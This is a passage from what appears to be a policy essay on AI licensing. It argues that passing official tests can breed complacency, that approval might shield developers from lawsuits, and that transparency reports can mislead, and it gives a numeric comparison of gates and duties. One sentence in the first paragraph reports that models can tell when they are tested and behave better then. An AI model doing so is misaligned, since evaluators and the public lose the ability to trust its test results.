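Gates also have a characteristic failure, which is that passing an official test may lead customers to trust a model more than they should and officials to turn to the next one. Newsom warned in his veto message that regulating only the largest models could create a false sense of security, and a test could do the same. Models can often tell when they are being tested, so a good result may partly reflect a model behaving better during the test than it would in ordinary use.

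Approval can also weaken other protections. In the United States, people injured by a medical device that went through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process often cannot sue the maker under state law. If an AI licence gave developers a similar defence, a poor test would let a dangerous model through and leave its victims without a remedy. A licensing law could preserve their right to sue by stating that approval does not excuse negligence.

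Complacency weakens the case for a gate, but a gate alone still beats duties alone when the immediate harm, X, is very large. Suppose people respond more slowly to an AI model that has passed the gate, so that a gate alone leaves a dangerous model uncorrected for 300 days instead of 200. If the gate catches 60 percent of dangerous models, X must then exceed about 133, instead of 67, for the gate to beat duties alone.

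Transparency reports can mislead in the same way. A long list of test results in a system card may reassure a customer who cannot tell whether the tests were good, and the results go out of date as soon as someone builds a better scaffold. It would help if licences and published risk assessments stated which tools and how much computing power the testers used, and expired when people outside the company could get materially better results.
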